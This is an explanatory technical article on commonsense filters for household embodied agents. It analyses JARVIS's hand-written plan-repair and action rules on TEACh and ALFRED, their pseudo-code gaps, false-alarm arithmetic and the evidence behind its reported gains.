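# Commonsense knowledge as a check on learned policies in embodied agents: filtering sub-goals and actions before execution

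## What a commonsense check does and where it sits in a household agent

An embodied agent is a program that controls a physical robot or a simulated figure and chooses its movements based on what its camera shows. A household agent does chores from instructions in ordinary English, such as "make a plate of toast", which it must turn into steps, grasps and switch presses. Most such agents are built around a learned policy, a model that maps the instruction and the camera images to the agent's next step. The model is trained on data, often recordings of finished chores. A commonsense check, or filter, is a separate component that compares the policy's proposal with everyday knowledge, such as that fridges open but tables do not, or that a full hand cannot pick anything up. It then accepts, changes or rejects the proposal before the agent acts on it.

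Suppose the instruction is to slice the bread. The policy locates the loaf and proposes (Slice, Bread), but the agent's hand is empty. The simulator rejects the action, which wastes a turn, and the policy may well propose it again.

A check could have intervened at two points. The agent first turns the instruction into sub-goals, each written as an action and an object, in this case (Navigate, Bread) and then (Slice, Bread). A task-level check goes through that list and tracks what the agent would be holding after each step. It finds that slicing has an unmet precondition (something that must be true before an action can succeed), so it inserts (Navigate, Knife) and (PickUp, Knife) before (Slice, Bread). An action-level check runs later, when the agent is at the loaf and about to slice, and replaces Slice with a search for a knife. The distinction between the two levels comes from *JARVIS*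 (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022).

The late check has an advantage over the early one because it uses current camera images rather than a guess about the room. But some mistakes are harder to fix when found late, and a few can't be undone. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that has to put a clean apple in the fridge but slices the only apple in the kitchen, after which no action can make the episode succeed.

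"Action" also covers steps of two quite different sizes. A skill is a high-level action such as "find a hand towel", which a separate controller expands into turning, scanning and walking. A primitive action is the smallest command the simulator accepts, such as MoveAhead or RotateRight. Checking a skill mostly requires facts about hands, containers and appliances. Checking MoveAhead requires information about whether a table is in the way, which usually comes from a semantic map, the agent's record of which objects are where. A result in *EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is consistent with this difference. Removing the camera images cut the performance of multimodal models by 40% to 70% on tasks made of low-level movements, but hardly changed it on tasks made of skills.

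Designers still build checks into new agents. In *ETA* (2026), an interface between the agent and the world checks each command's prerequisites, allows only one state-changing action at a time, and requires a fresh observation before the next action that depends on the state of the room. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, argues that policies that map images directly to motor commands have no way to recover from their own errors, and that making the policies larger will not by itself give them one.

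### Simulators and task sets

Three families of simulator are relevant here. *AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017) provides near-photorealistic rooms in which an agent can move around and handle objects. *VirtualHome* (2018) represents a chore as a short program with one action and its objects on each line: walk to the living room, find the television, switch it on. *Habitat* (2019) began as a fast simulator with a library for tasks such as navigation. *Habitat 2.0* (2021) added physics, apartments with drawers and cabinets that open, and chores such as tidying the house and setting the table.

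ALFRED is a set of tasks in AI2-THOR. It pairs 25,743 written instructions with 8,055 demonstrations in 120 rooms, and covers seven types of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The agent has five actions for moving and looking, seven for handling objects (Pickup, Put, Open, Close, ToggleOn, ToggleOff and Slice), and Stop. A demonstration averages 50 actions, and a task has about 7.5 sub-goals.

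Shridhar and colleagues generated the demonstrations with a planning program that used explicit rules about what each action requires and had full information about the room. The policy gets only the finished action sequences and the camera's view. The planner's rules prevent it from trying to slice something without a knife, so a policy that imitates the planner has no examples of what happens when an agent tries this.

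The first policies trained this way completed at most 4% of test tasks in seen rooms (rooms that appeared in training) and 0.5% in unseen ones, where people completed 91%. Missing prerequisites explain only part of these failures. Shridhar and colleagues also tested single sub-goals, using the expert's actions to bring the agent to the start of each one. Even with the knife already in hand, their best-known variant succeeded at slicing 25% of the time in seen rooms and 12% in unseen ones, so a rule about knives would not have prevented most of those failures. Models have improved a great deal since, and researchers still use the tasks. *AgentSpec* (2026), for example, uses seven ALFRED tasks, one of each type, and gives the agent a list of the objects visible within 1.5 metres.

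*TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021), also set in AI2-THOR, replaces the written instruction with a conversation between two crowdworkers. The Commander could look up the task and the locations of objects, the Follower moved around the room and did the work, and they could communicate only by text chat. The dataset has 3,047 sessions, with tasks ranging from watering a plant to preparing breakfast and an average of about 130 Follower actions per session. Because people produced the sessions, they include mistakes and corrections.

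Two of the TEACh tests recur in work on commonsense checks. In Execution from Dialog History (EDH), the agent receives the conversation and the actions up to some point in a session and must reproduce the changes the human Follower made next. In Trajectory from Dialog (TfD), it receives the entire conversation and must do the whole task from the start. *Don't Copy the Teacher* (2022) illustrates the difference with a Commander who asks for coffee in a clean mug, mentions that the mugs are in the microwave, and answers a question about how many. The agent succeeds under TfD if it makes the coffee, while EDH requires only the work between one message from the Commander and the next.

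TfD is far harder than EDH. Padmakumar and colleagues adapted the Episodic Transformer, a policy from ALFRED, and in unseen test rooms it finished about 5% of EDH episodes and 0.17% of TfD episodes.

### How the tests keep score

Success rate is the share of episodes in which every required change to the household is in place at the end. Goal-condition success gives partial credit by measuring the share of required changes achieved, averaged over episodes. Shridhar and colleagues use the example of putting a hot potato slice on the counter, which has four conditions: a potato is sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the same slice is both hot and on the counter. An agent that slices the potato and carries a cold slice to the counter meets two of the four conditions, but the episode counts as a failure for success rate.

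Both task sets also report versions weighted by path length. If the reference demonstration took E actions and the agent took A, the weighted score is

score × E / max(E, A).

Under the weighted score, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the demonstration gets half credit, and one that takes fewer gets no bonus. A check that adds unnecessary actions can therefore raise the success rate while the weighted score stays the same or falls.

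An episode also ends early if too many actions fail in the simulator. The limit is 10 failed actions in ALFRED and 30 in TEACh, and both cap episodes at 1,000 steps. When a check blocks an action that would fail, that action doesn't count toward the failure limit, even if the check can't suggest a better one. But these scores depend on the final state of the room, so an agent that did something dangerous along the way can still get a perfect score.

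### Kinds of error

| Kind of error | Example | How a check could recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible action for the object | Opening a shelf | The object does not have that affordance (what an object allows to be done to it) |
| Missing prerequisite | Slicing bread without ever having held a knife | The precondition is false now and was never true |
| Wrong order | Picking up the knife, putting it down, then slicing | The precondition is false now but was true earlier |
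| Redundant step | Switching on a lamp that is already on | The effect already holds |
| Wrong object | Putting the chicken on the bare table when the meal needs a plate | The step runs, but does not serve the goal |
| Spatial failure | Reaching for a mug from across the room; walking into a table | Distance, line of sight or free floor |
| Physical hazard | Heating a fork in the microwave | The step may run and even serve the goal, but does damage |

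The first four rows follow *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a diagnostic benchmark for language models that plan chores. Its software classifies a failed step by testing, in this order, whether the object permits the action at all, whether the intended effect already holds, and whether the preconditions are true. If a precondition is false, the software searches the earlier states. It labels the failure a missing step if the precondition never held, and a wrong order if it held earlier but lapsed.

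The order in which the check runs its tests determines how it repairs a step. Suppose an agent with full hands tries to open a fridge that is already open. The step is redundant, and it also fails a precondition because the agent has no free hand. The check tests for redundancy first, so it correctly deletes the step. If it tested preconditions first, it would make the agent unnecessarily put down what it is holding.

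Li and colleagues ran 18 language models on chores from VirtualHome and from BEHAVIOR, a benchmark with longer tasks (14.6 steps on average). The models received a written description of the room instead of camera images, so the results reflect errors in planning, not perception. Missing steps were the main error on BEHAVIOR, spoiling 36% of GPT-4o's action plans, compared with 9% for steps in the wrong order and 1% for impossible actions. For o1-preview, the strongest model in the comparison, missing steps fell to 6%. When the models wrote sub-goals for VirtualHome, however, the most common error was a redundant step, often because the model planned for something that was already true at the start.

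A plan can run to the end without reaching its goal. On BEHAVIOR, 91% of o1-preview's plans ran to the end, but 81% reached the goal. A check that only tests whether each step can be carried out can't catch the failures that make up this ten-point difference. Choosing the wrong object is one such failure. For the task "serve a meal", every model set the goal of chicken on the table instead of chicken on a plate, and a simulator allows an agent to put chicken on a table.

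Spatial failures rarely arise when the room is described as a written list, but they become common once the agent has a body. *E2CL* (2024), a method for learning from errors, sorts a household environment's error messages into eight categories. One category is an agent standing too far from its target. Another is an object inside a closed container, which counts as a missing prerequisite in the table above because adding an Open step fixes it.

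Hazards differ from the other problems because the simulator may allow a hazardous action and the task may still succeed. A guardrail is a check meant to stop harmful actions rather than ones that would only fail.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Hand-written rules are the oldest source of commonsense knowledge. A rule such as "picking up requires an empty hand" is exact, and anyone can read it, but hand-written rules can leave many situations uncovered. Padmakumar and colleagues spent about 150 hours writing rules for a pair of agents to do TEACh tasks together, and the pair finished 24.4% of sessions. They had no working rules for boiling a potato, making toast, making a sandwich or preparing breakfast. This was a harder test than a check would face, because the rules had to produce every step rather than only recognise bad ones.

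A general language model covers far more household situations, because its training text describes most of what people do at home. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, asked large models such as GPT-3 for plans in VirtualHome and found them sensible but mostly impossible to run. They then replaced each proposed step with the most similar action that the simulator accepts, and fed the replacement back to the model before it wrote the next step. The share of plans that could run rose from 18% to 79%. But a plan that runs can still be wrong, and the paper gives the example of a program that makes the agent wander around the house. Human judges rated the plans with replaced steps as less correct, presumably because the closest accepted action sometimes does something different from what the model proposed.

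Language models also lack some of the knowledge a commonsense check needs most. People seldom write down what everyone takes for granted, such as the plate under the chicken, and Li and colleagues found that the models often leave out these unstated preconditions.

The remaining source is failed actions. Every action that a simulator rejects is a labelled example of a bad step, and a model can train on these examples, as in *E2CL*. A verifier is a model that judges whether a proposed action is correct, and it is zero-shot if nobody trained it for that task. A trained verifier can learn regularities that nobody thought to write down, but only for the kinds of failure in its data. ALFRED's planner-generated demonstrations contain no failures.

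### When a check helps

Checks from all three sources are sometimes wrong. When Li and colleagues let GPT-4o revise its BEHAVIOR plans after an error message, its task success rose from 47% to 59%, but 3% of plans now contained redundant steps, up from none. A false alarm, where the check rejects or changes a correct step, can do more harm by causing a task that was going well to fail. Simple arithmetic shows how many false alarms an agent can tolerate.

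Let p be the probability that the policy's next step is right. Let the check catch a share c of the wrong steps and put a right step in place of a share r of those it catches, so that it repairs a share cr of all wrong steps. Let it spoil a share f of the right ones. After the check, a step is right with probability

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)cr.

The check helps if this exceeds p, which is the case when f is below (1 − p)cr / p.

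If a policy is right 95% of the time and a task has 15 steps that must all be right, the agent succeeds about 46% of the time without a check (0.95 to the power of 15). A check that repairs 40% of wrong steps raises success to about 55% if it spoils 1% of right steps, but lowers it to about 40% if it spoils 3%. The break-even point is near 2.1%. It is this low because right steps outnumber wrong ones nineteen to one, which gives the check many more chances to spoil a step than to repair one.

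A longer task magnifies the benefit or harm of a check but does not move the break-even point. Over 50 steps, the same policy succeeds about 8% of the time alone, 13% with the better check and 5% with the worse one. The break-even point depends on the quality of the policy. With p at 0.8, the same check could spoil one right step in ten before it did harm. With p at 0.99, the limit is about one in 250. A check that helped a weak policy may therefore harm the stronger one that replaces it, unless the check's false alarms also fall.

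These illustrative figures assume that steps succeed or fail independently. Real errors cluster, because an agent that mistakes a butter knife for a bread knife will get several steps wrong in a row, and a check that catches the first error may prevent the rest. The formula also leaves out retries after a refusal. Finally, f includes only the correct steps that the check causes to fail permanently. If a false alarm makes the agent look again and then carry on, the few extra actions lower the path-weighted score but not the success rate.

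## JARVIS: hand-written rules that repair plans and replace failing moves

JARVIS is an agent for TEACh, a set of household tasks in which the instruction is a chat between two people. A language model turns the chat into sub-goals, vision models build a map of the room, and hand-written rules check first the list of sub-goals and then each action. Zheng and colleagues call this design neuro-symbolic, meaning that it applies explicit logic to the outputs of neural networks. They posted the work in 2022 and published it in conference proceedings in 2025.

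JARVIS applies hand-written rules to the output of two learned policies. The first, a language model, generates a list of sub-goals, and the task-level check revises the whole list once, before the agent moves. The second, the Goal Transformer, predicts a movement at every step, and the action-level rules determine whether the agent uses that prediction, follows a planned path or handles the object. Actions at this level are primitive, such as Forward and Pickup.

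### From a chat to a list of sub-goals

The language model is BART, which is small by current standards. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned it on TEACh to continue a list:

Ĝ(t:T) = BART(D, G(0:t−1))

Here D is the conversation, G(0:t−1) is the list of sub-goals already completed, and Ĝ(t:T) is the predicted list of remaining sub-goals. In Trajectory from Dialog (TfD), the agent does the whole task from the start, so it has no completed sub-goals and the input is D alone. Zheng and colleagues trained a separate copy of BART for each of the two tests.

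TEACh records primitive actions, not sub-goals, so a fixed rule converts the actions into sub-goals to make the training data. Each interaction with an object becomes a sub-goal of the same name, and the movements before it become a single Navigate sub-goal with that object as the target. For example, the sequence "Forward, Forward, Turn Left, Pickup Cup" becomes (Navigate, Cup), (PickUp, Cup).

In one of the TfD examples, the agent has to put a cloth in the bathtub, and BART generates the plan (Navigate, Cloth), (PickUp, Cloth), (Navigate, Bathtub), (Place, Bathtub). The Place sub-goal specifies the destination but not the object being placed. If the agent were holding soap, (Place, Bathtub) would put the soap in the bathtub, so the meaning of a plan depends on what the agent is holding at each point.

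BART is trained to match the human's sub-goals word by word, and this objective does not measure whether the agent could carry out the list. The check is meant to catch lists that resemble the training examples but cannot be carried out, such as one that includes slicing bread but never mentions a knife.

TEACh has a third test, Two-Agent Task Completion, in which programs play both the Commander and the Follower. JARVIS splits its rules between them. The Commander checks the simulator for changes that still need to be made in the household, applies the task-level rules and sends instructions built from templates. The Follower carries out these instructions using the action-level rules.

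### The map

At every step, a vision model called Mask R-CNN outlines the objects in the camera image and classifies them. A second network estimates each pixel's depth in five-centimetre steps, up to five metres. JARVIS combines both outputs with the camera's position to build a 3D cloud of labelled points, then flattens it into a floor plan.

The floor plan is a grid of 240 by 240 cells, each five centimetres square, so it covers twelve metres on a side. Each type of object has its own layer, and another layer marks obstacles. The mug layer shows where mugs are but doesn't distinguish between them, which suits sub-goals that ask for "Mug" rather than a particular one. The floor plan also discards height, so a loaf on a shelf and a loaf on the counter below it would land in the same cell.

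### The rules in symbols

Zheng and colleagues write the rules as predicates, which are statements that are true or false of an object or the agent. The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

Pick(agent, x) = ¬IsGrasped(agent) ∧ Movable(x)

Place(agent, x) = IsGrasped(agent) ∧ IsReceptacle(x)

Slice(agent, x) = Pick(agent, "Knife") ∧ Sliceable(x)

The agent can pick up x if its hand is empty and x is movable. It can place an object on x if it is holding the object and x can support other objects. It can slice x if it has picked up a knife and a knife can cut x.

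The third line, read strictly, contains a slip. Pick(agent, "Knife") requires an empty hand, so an agent already holding the knife would fail the test for slicing. Zheng and colleagues mean that the knife must be in the agent's hand, which is the condition their algorithm uses.

JARVIS looks up the affordances Movable, Sliceable and IsReceptacle in hand-made lists of object types. Two more lists cover objects that open and objects that switch on and off. The simulator, AI2-THOR, has similar categories. Its developer, Ai2, documents one property for whether the agent can open an object and another for whether the object is open now. JARVIS's lists contain only the first kind of information, so the task-level check has no record of whether a particular fridge is already open.

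### Algorithm 2: repairing the plan

The task-level check, part of Zheng and colleagues' Algorithm 2, goes through BART's list of sub-goals from top to bottom and applies short rules to each one. It tracks only what the agent would be holding, starting with an empty hand.

1. For PickUp, the check deletes the step if the object is not movable. Otherwise, if the simulated hand is full, it inserts (Place, CounterTop) first. It then records the new object as held.
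2. For Place, it deletes the step if the destination cannot support anything. Otherwise it records the hand as empty.
3. For Slice, it deletes the step if the object is not sliceable. Otherwise, if the hand is empty, it inserts (PickUp, Knife). If the hand holds something other than a knife, it inserts (Place, CounterTop) and then (PickUp, Knife). Either way it records a knife in the hand.
4. For Open, Close, ToggleOn and ToggleOff, it deletes the step if the object lacks the affordance.

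Navigate and Pour have no rule, so they pass through unchanged. The whole function takes fewer than forty printed lines.

Suppose BART writes four sub-goals (leaving out the Navigate steps): PickUp Mug, Slice Bread, PickUp Bread, Place Plate.

| Sub-goal from BART | Simulated hand before | Response | Simulated hand after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (PickUp, Mug) | Empty | Keep | Mug |
| (Slice, Bread) | Mug | Insert (Place, CounterTop) and (PickUp, Knife) before it | Knife |
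| (PickUp, Bread) | Knife | Insert (Place, CounterTop) before it | Bread |
| (Place, Plate) | Bread | Keep | Empty |

The repaired plan has seven sub-goals: PickUp Mug, Place CounterTop, PickUp Knife, Slice Bread, Place CounterTop, PickUp Bread, Place Plate. The agent now has an empty hand before every pickup, slices the bread with a knife, and puts the bread on the plate. It can execute this plan as far as hands and affordances go.

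The mug may be in the plan because BART wrote "Mug" instead of "Knife", in which case the agent should never touch it. Or perhaps the person also asked for coffee, and the model left out the steps that use the mug. The check produces the same seven sub-goals in both cases, in which the agent puts the mug on the counter to free its hand and never picks it up again.

Zheng and colleagues show a real error of this sort. The task in the conversation was to put all the potatoes on a plate, but BART planned to put one slice of potato and some tomato there. Potatoes and tomatoes are both movable and a plate supports both, so the plan breaks no rule.

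The printed loop doesn't quite work if implemented literally, because it changes the list of sub-goals while reading it. Inserting a step before position i pushes the current sub-goal to position i + 1, where the loop processes it again. On the second visit to (PickUp, Bread), the simulated hand already contains bread, so the check inserts another (Place, CounterTop), and then another. When the loop deletes a step, the next sub-goal moves into that position and the loop skips it. The trace above assumes that the loop reads from the original list and writes to a new one, which fixes both problems.

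The repair sends the agent on a detour, which lowers the path-weighted score. BART's full plan would contain (Navigate, Bread) just before (Slice, Bread), and the check inserts its steps between the two. The agent therefore carries the mug to the bread and then to the counter, goes to find the knife, and returns to the bread.

### Errors the task-level check misses, and some it adds

The paper is inconsistent about the rule for placing objects. The predicate requires the agent to be holding something, and according to the accompanying text, the check removes a Place step when the hand is empty. But Algorithm 2, as printed, tests only whether the destination is a receptacle. The omission matters most after a deletion. If BART outputs (PickUp, Sink), (Place, CounterTop), the check deletes the first step because sinks don't move, but the printed version keeps the second, so the agent arrives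 at the counter with nothing to put down. The pseudo-code is only a summary, so the program may well contain the missing test.

A more serious problem is that the check assumes the agent's hand starts empty. In Execution from Dialog History (EDH), the agent takes over partway through a session, and Padmakumar and colleagues report that it inherits about 87 earlier actions on average. The human Follower may have been holding something when the agent took over. Suppose it was a knife, and the Commander has just asked for sliced bread. BART correctly outputs (Slice, Bread), but the check inserts (PickUp, Knife), which the simulator rejects because the hand is already full.

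The check could easily avoid this false alarm by running the same bookkeeping over the past sub-goals to find what the agent is holding. Algorithm 2 already converts the earlier actions into a list of past sub-goals, but it passes that list to BART and not to the check.

The check also has no test for redundant steps. Suppose BART gets the order wrong and outputs (Slice, Bread), (PickUp, Knife). The check inserts (PickUp, Knife) before the slicing. It then reaches BART's original (PickUp, Knife), finds the simulated hand full, and inserts (Place, CounterTop). The repaired plan is (PickUp, Knife), (Slice, Bread), (Place, CounterTop), (PickUp, Knife), so the agent puts the knife down and picks it up again. Comparing the requested object with the held one would have removed the last two steps. This example suggests that the check can insert and delete steps but can't reorder them.

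Other gaps follow from tracking nothing except the hand:

- Switching on a lamp that is already on passes, and so does pouring from a knife.
- The names have to match exactly. An agent that plans to use a ButterKnife will put it down and fetch a Knife, whether or not the first would have cut the bread.
- The check has no record that slicing changes the bread. In the simulator, slicing an apple can create several new objects of a type called AppleSliced, according to Ai2's *object state changes*.

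The repairs are also hard-coded. The agent puts whatever it is holding on a countertop, which makes sense in a kitchen. But TEACh also sets some tidying tasks in bedrooms and living rooms, which may have no countertop. The agent would then search for one until it ran out of steps. The task-level function doesn't use the map, so it can't choose a table the agent has already seen.

### Algorithm 3: choosing the next primitive action

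JARVIS works through the repaired list one sub-goal at a time. Algorithm 3 runs before every primitive action and chooses that action mostly by checking whether the target is on the map, whether it is within 0.5 metres (ten map cells), and whether it is in the current camera image. For the sub-goal (PickUp, Knife), it chooses as follows:

| Knife on the map? | Within 0.5 metres? | In the current image? | Next action |
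|---|---|---|---|
| No | Unknown | Either | The Goal Transformer's proposed movement |
| Yes | No | Either | One movement along the planned path |
| Yes | Yes | No | A small turn or movement to bring the knife into view |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Pickup |

The path planner takes over as soon as the map contains the target. It uses the Fast Marching Method, which calculates the distance from the target to each free cell as if a wave were spreading outwards and bending around obstacles. The agent moves to the neighbouring free cell with the shortest remaining distance. The planner is not learned, and the quality of its route depends on the accuracy of the map.

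The Goal Transformer controls the agent only while the target is missing from the map. It is a modified version of the Episodic Transformer, the baseline policy for TEACh. Zheng and colleagues trained it to predict a person's next actions from the sub-goals, past images and past actions. In a kitchen, it might learn that people looking for a knife tend to head for the counters. They trained it on the correct sub-goals from human sessions, but at test time it receives BART's list, including any mistakes.

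In JARVIS, the Goal Transformer chooses among six movements: forward, backward, sidestep left, sidestep right, turn left and turn right. It can't pick up or open anything. Algorithm 3 runs it at every step but discards its output whenever the map already contains the target. The learned policy therefore has little influence on movement in a room the agent has thoroughly explored.

Handling an object requires the last row of the table. In symbols, with Observe meaning that the object is in the current image,

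Interactive(action, x) = Observe(x) ∧ Near(x, 0.5)

This mirrors the simulator's own conditions. Unless a designer overrides the restriction, AI2-THOR blocks interaction with an object that is out of the frame or beyond a set distance. In TEACh, the target also needs to be in view because the agent selects an object by pointing to a spot in its camera image. To allow for small errors in pointing, Padmakumar and colleagues' software searches a ten-by-ten-pixel patch around the spot and selects an object there that allows the requested action.

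The definition of Interactive takes the action as an argument but doesn't use it, so picking up, slicing and switching on all have the same two conditions, regardless of what the agent is holding.

### Tests before an action and reactions after it

Parts of Algorithm 3 act before a move fails. The tests for distance and visibility can prevent a failed Pickup, and the path planner steers the agent around obstacles. Both depend on the depth estimates. If the network places the knife 20 centimetres too close, the distance test passes but the Pickup still fails in the simulator.

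The rest responds to failures, so JARVIS first has to detect them. It compares the current camera image with the previous one and treats the last action as successful if enough pixels have changed. The simulator also returns a success signal, which the surrounding program, Algorithm 1, uses to count failures, but Algorithm 3 doesn't receive it.

This test is reasonable for movement, since a step forward changes the whole image and a step into a wall changes almost nothing. Picking something up also changes the image, because a held object stays in the camera's view, according to Ai2's *interactive physics*. But a small object might change too few pixels to pass the threshold, and the test doesn't identify what changed. If a fork lies next to the knife, the ten-by-ten patch could select the fork. The pickup would count as a success because the pixels changed, and the agent would proceed as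 though it had a knife.

When the image has barely changed, JARVIS assumes a collision and records the agent's position and the movement that caused it. The corresponding predicate is

Collision(x, y) = Move(x, y) ∧ ¬Success(x, y)

where Move(x, y) is true if the map has a path of empty cells from y to x. A collision in this sense is a mistake in the map: the path looked free and the movement failed anyway. After recording it, the planner can choose another route.

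The next line is the only one that replaces a proposed action outright. If the last action failed and the new proposal is the same action, JARVIS substitutes a random movement, avoiding those in its record of collisions. The accompanying text describes a less drastic version, in which the agent first tries the Goal Transformer's suggestion and moves at random only if that would also repeat the collision.

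The rule targets the learned policy's tendency to repeat a failing move. Zheng and colleagues show the Episodic Transformer facing a wall and repeatedly predicting Forward, never getting away. A random sidestep or turn changes the image, and the policy may then propose a different move. The rule doesn't catch a policy that alternates between left and right turns, because each turn changes the image and therefore counts as a success.

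As printed, JARVIS checks planned paths in advance but exploratory moves only after they fail, so its replacement rule is a reaction rather than a filter in the stricter sense. Algorithm 3 never compares the Goal Transformer's proposed move with the obstacle map before the agent executes it. If the map shows a table directly ahead and the policy proposes Forward, the agent walks into the table, and only a second attempt triggers the replacement. Zheng and colleagues write that movements should have a free path, so the program may be stricter than the pseudo-code.

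The scoring loop in Algorithm 1 adds to the failure count only when an interaction fails, so walking into a table uses one of the 1,000 steps but none of the 30 permitted failures. A failed Pickup or Slice uses one of each.

Another rule covers objects that aren't where the map puts them. The agent goes to the recorded place, turns and moves around, and if it still can't see the target after several attempts, it marks the detection as false. Without this rule, the agent could spend the rest of the episode stuck in the same corner because of one misidentified object.

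Another problem with the printed pseudo-code, read literally, is that it moves on to the next sub-goal after any successful action, even a single step forward. The agent would mark (PickUp, Knife) as complete after its first step towards the knife. A working version has to advance only when the agent has completed the sub-goal.

### Failures that fall between the two levels

The task-level check runs before the agent acts, so it assumes that every earlier sub-goal succeeds, and JARVIS doesn't run it again later. In the repaired bread plan, the agent might leave the drawer with a fork, or with nothing, while the pixel test still passes. The next sub-goal is (Slice, Bread). The agent would walk to the loaf, and once the loaf was in view and within half a metre, Algorithm 3 would issue the Slice command even though the agent has no knife.

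An action-level check of what the agent is holding could prevent this and send the agent back for the knife. JARVIS has the necessary rule only at the task level, where the simulated hand holds a knife because the plan includes picking one up. Algorithm 3 updates the planner's record after each apparent success, but none of its printed lines checks that record before an interaction. The simulator rejects the Slice, the agent makes a random movement, and then it can try to slice again. Zheng and colleagues attribute such errors to misjudging whether an earlier PickUp or Place had worked, and say the action-level rules need refining for these cases.

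Neither the task-level nor the action-level rules can repair a plan that omits opening a closed container. Suppose the bread is in the fridge and BART outputs only (Navigate, Bread), (PickUp, Bread). The task-level rules delete Open for objects that don't open, but no listed rule inserts it. The action-level rules don't help either, because the camera never sees the bread and so the map never contains it. The Goal Transformer keeps choosing among six movements, none of which opens a door, so the agent can pass the fridge repeatedly without finding the bread.

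The missing rule is hard to write because the repair depends on where the object is. Slicing always needs a knife, so one fixed repair covers every case. Picking up bread needs an Open step only if the bread is in something closed, and the repair has to name the container. A list of object types doesn't give the bread's location, but the dialogue sometimes does. In the sample dialogue from Padmakumar and colleagues' instructions to crowdworkers, the Commander says that the bread is inside the fridge, and a BART model that uses such a remark can generate (Open, Fridge) itself. Later systems ask a language model for the repair instead of looking it up in a table.

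The same instructions included a reminder for the people playing the robot to open drawers and cabinets while searching. JARVIS has no equivalent rule, and its designers list unopened containers among the likely reasons the agent fails to find or pick up an object.

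## What the JARVIS results and failure counts show

The baseline for JARVIS in 2022 was the Episodic Transformer, a single network with no explicit plan, map or rules. At every step it uses the conversation and the earlier images and actions to predict the next action and, for an interaction, the type of object. If it predicts Pickup and Mug, a vision model outlines a mug in the current image and the agent points to the middle of the outline. Padmakumar and colleagues trained it to imitate the human Followers' recorded actions.

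Zheng and colleagues report these success rates, in percent:

| Test | Rooms | Episodic Transformer | JARVIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDH, validation | Seen | 8.4 | 15.1 |
| EDH, validation | Unseen | 6.1 | 15.8 |
| EDH, test set | Seen | 6.3 | 16.7 |
| EDH, test set | Unseen | 2.3 (probably 5.3) | 15.2 |
| TfD, validation | Seen | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| TfD, validation | Unseen | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| EDH, few-shot | Seen | 6.1 | 10.7 |
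| EDH, few-shot | Unseen | 6.0 | 13.7 |
| TfD, few-shot | Seen | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| TfD, few-shot | Unseen | 0.0 | 0.3 |

JARVIS scored highest in every comparison, and on EDH it did about as well in unseen rooms as in seen ones. Later agents have passed these scores.

Two of the baseline figures make the gain look larger than it was. The 2.3% on the unseen test set is probably a misprint. One variant of the Episodic Transformer in Padmakumar and colleagues' results matches every other number in that row after rounding, but its unseen success rate is 5.29%. If that is the correct figure, JARVIS roughly tripled the baseline, rather than raising it nearly sevenfold as the printed figures imply. On the unseen validation set, the baseline is listed at 6.1%, but JARVIS only doubled the 7.8% reached by an Episodic Transformer variant that started from weights trained on ALFRED with extra synthetic instructions.

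The TfD numbers are tiny. The unseen validation set has 612 sessions, so 1.8% is about 11 successes and 0.5% is about 3.

For the few-shot runs, Zheng and colleagues trained on ten examples of each of TEACh's 12 task types. They attribute JARVIS's continued lead partly to its commonsense rules, which need no training data. But the smaller training set hurt JARVIS at least as much as it hurt the baseline, the Episodic Transformer. In unseen EDH rooms, the Episodic Transformer's success rate barely fell (6.1% to 6.0%), while JARVIS's fell by two percentage points. In seen rooms, both lost a little over a quarter of their success rate. The only models they mention retraining are BART and the Goal Transformer, so the vision models presumably still benefited from the full training set.

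### Other explanations for the gain

Showing that the checks caused the gain would require comparing two agents that differ only in the checks. JARVIS also has a map, a path planner and a language model that writes a plan, all of which the Episodic Transformer lacks. There is some evidence that each of these components helps without JARVIS's rules.

The planner probably matters because the Episodic Transformer made so little use of the conversation. When Padmakumar and colleagues removed the language input, the model still completed 3.9% of unseen EDH episodes, compared with 4.3% to 7.8% for the variants that had it. Even a mediocre list of sub-goals extracted from the chat gives an agent information that the baseline mostly did not use.

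A list of sub-goals also prevents some loops. *Don't Copy the Teacher* found that the Episodic Transformer put an object down and immediately picked it up again in 47% of unseen episodes. The human demonstrations contain the same pointless pair of actions 28% of the time, so the policy learned the pattern and repeated it more often than people did. FILM, a modular agent that the same paper adapted to TEACh, never did this. It has a map and a language model that fills in plan templates, and it advances through the plan one step at a time. FILM reached 10.2% on unseen EDH, against 7.8% for the Episodic Transformer, and 2.9% on unseen TfD, against 1.8% for JARVIS. It does so without JARVIS's rules, although a plan template is also a kind of hand-written knowledge. A template for slicing can include the knife from the start, so no check has to add it.

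Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *DANLI*, provide a cleaner comparison for navigation. They split the Episodic Transformer in two, with one network choosing a destination such as "go to the mug" and another choosing the movements. The split alone barely changed success on unseen EDH (8.4% to 8.6%). When they replaced the movement network with a navigator that gets the target's true location from the simulator, success rose to 12.5%. Neither version has commonsense rules. Zhang and colleagues used a re-divided validation set, so 12.5% can't be compared directly with JARVIS's 15.8%, but changing the navigation alone added about four points, a large part of the kind of difference at issue.

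### What the ablation table leaves out

Zheng and colleagues tested JARVIS's parts in four further runs. These are the success rates in unseen rooms, in percent:

| Run | EDH | TfD |
|---|---|---|
| Full JARVIS | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| BART's sub-goals, with the agent teleported to each target | 18.8 | 10.2 |
| True sub-goals, JARVIS's own vision | 30.5 | 1.8 |
| True sub-goals and true vision | 60.9 | 12.6 |
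| No Goal Transformer | 15.7 | 1.8 |

Only the last run is strictly an ablation, because it removes a component. The other three replace a component with perfect information. No run removes the task-level or action-level rules.

Zheng and colleagues nevertheless treat the 60.9% as support for their reasoning module, because it suggests that the module usually finds the right actions when given correct sub-goals and a correct view of the room. That fairly describes the executor, meaning everything that turns a sub-goal into movements and interactions.

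The 60% score with true sub-goals and true vision is weak evidence of how much the rules help, because they have the least to repair in this run. The true sub-goals come from sessions that people completed successfully, so the task-level check has almost no errors to find. True vision removes most of the map errors that the action-level rules are meant to handle. Nobody ran an executor with no rules beyond "walk to the target and act on it", which might have scored 60% too, or 40%.

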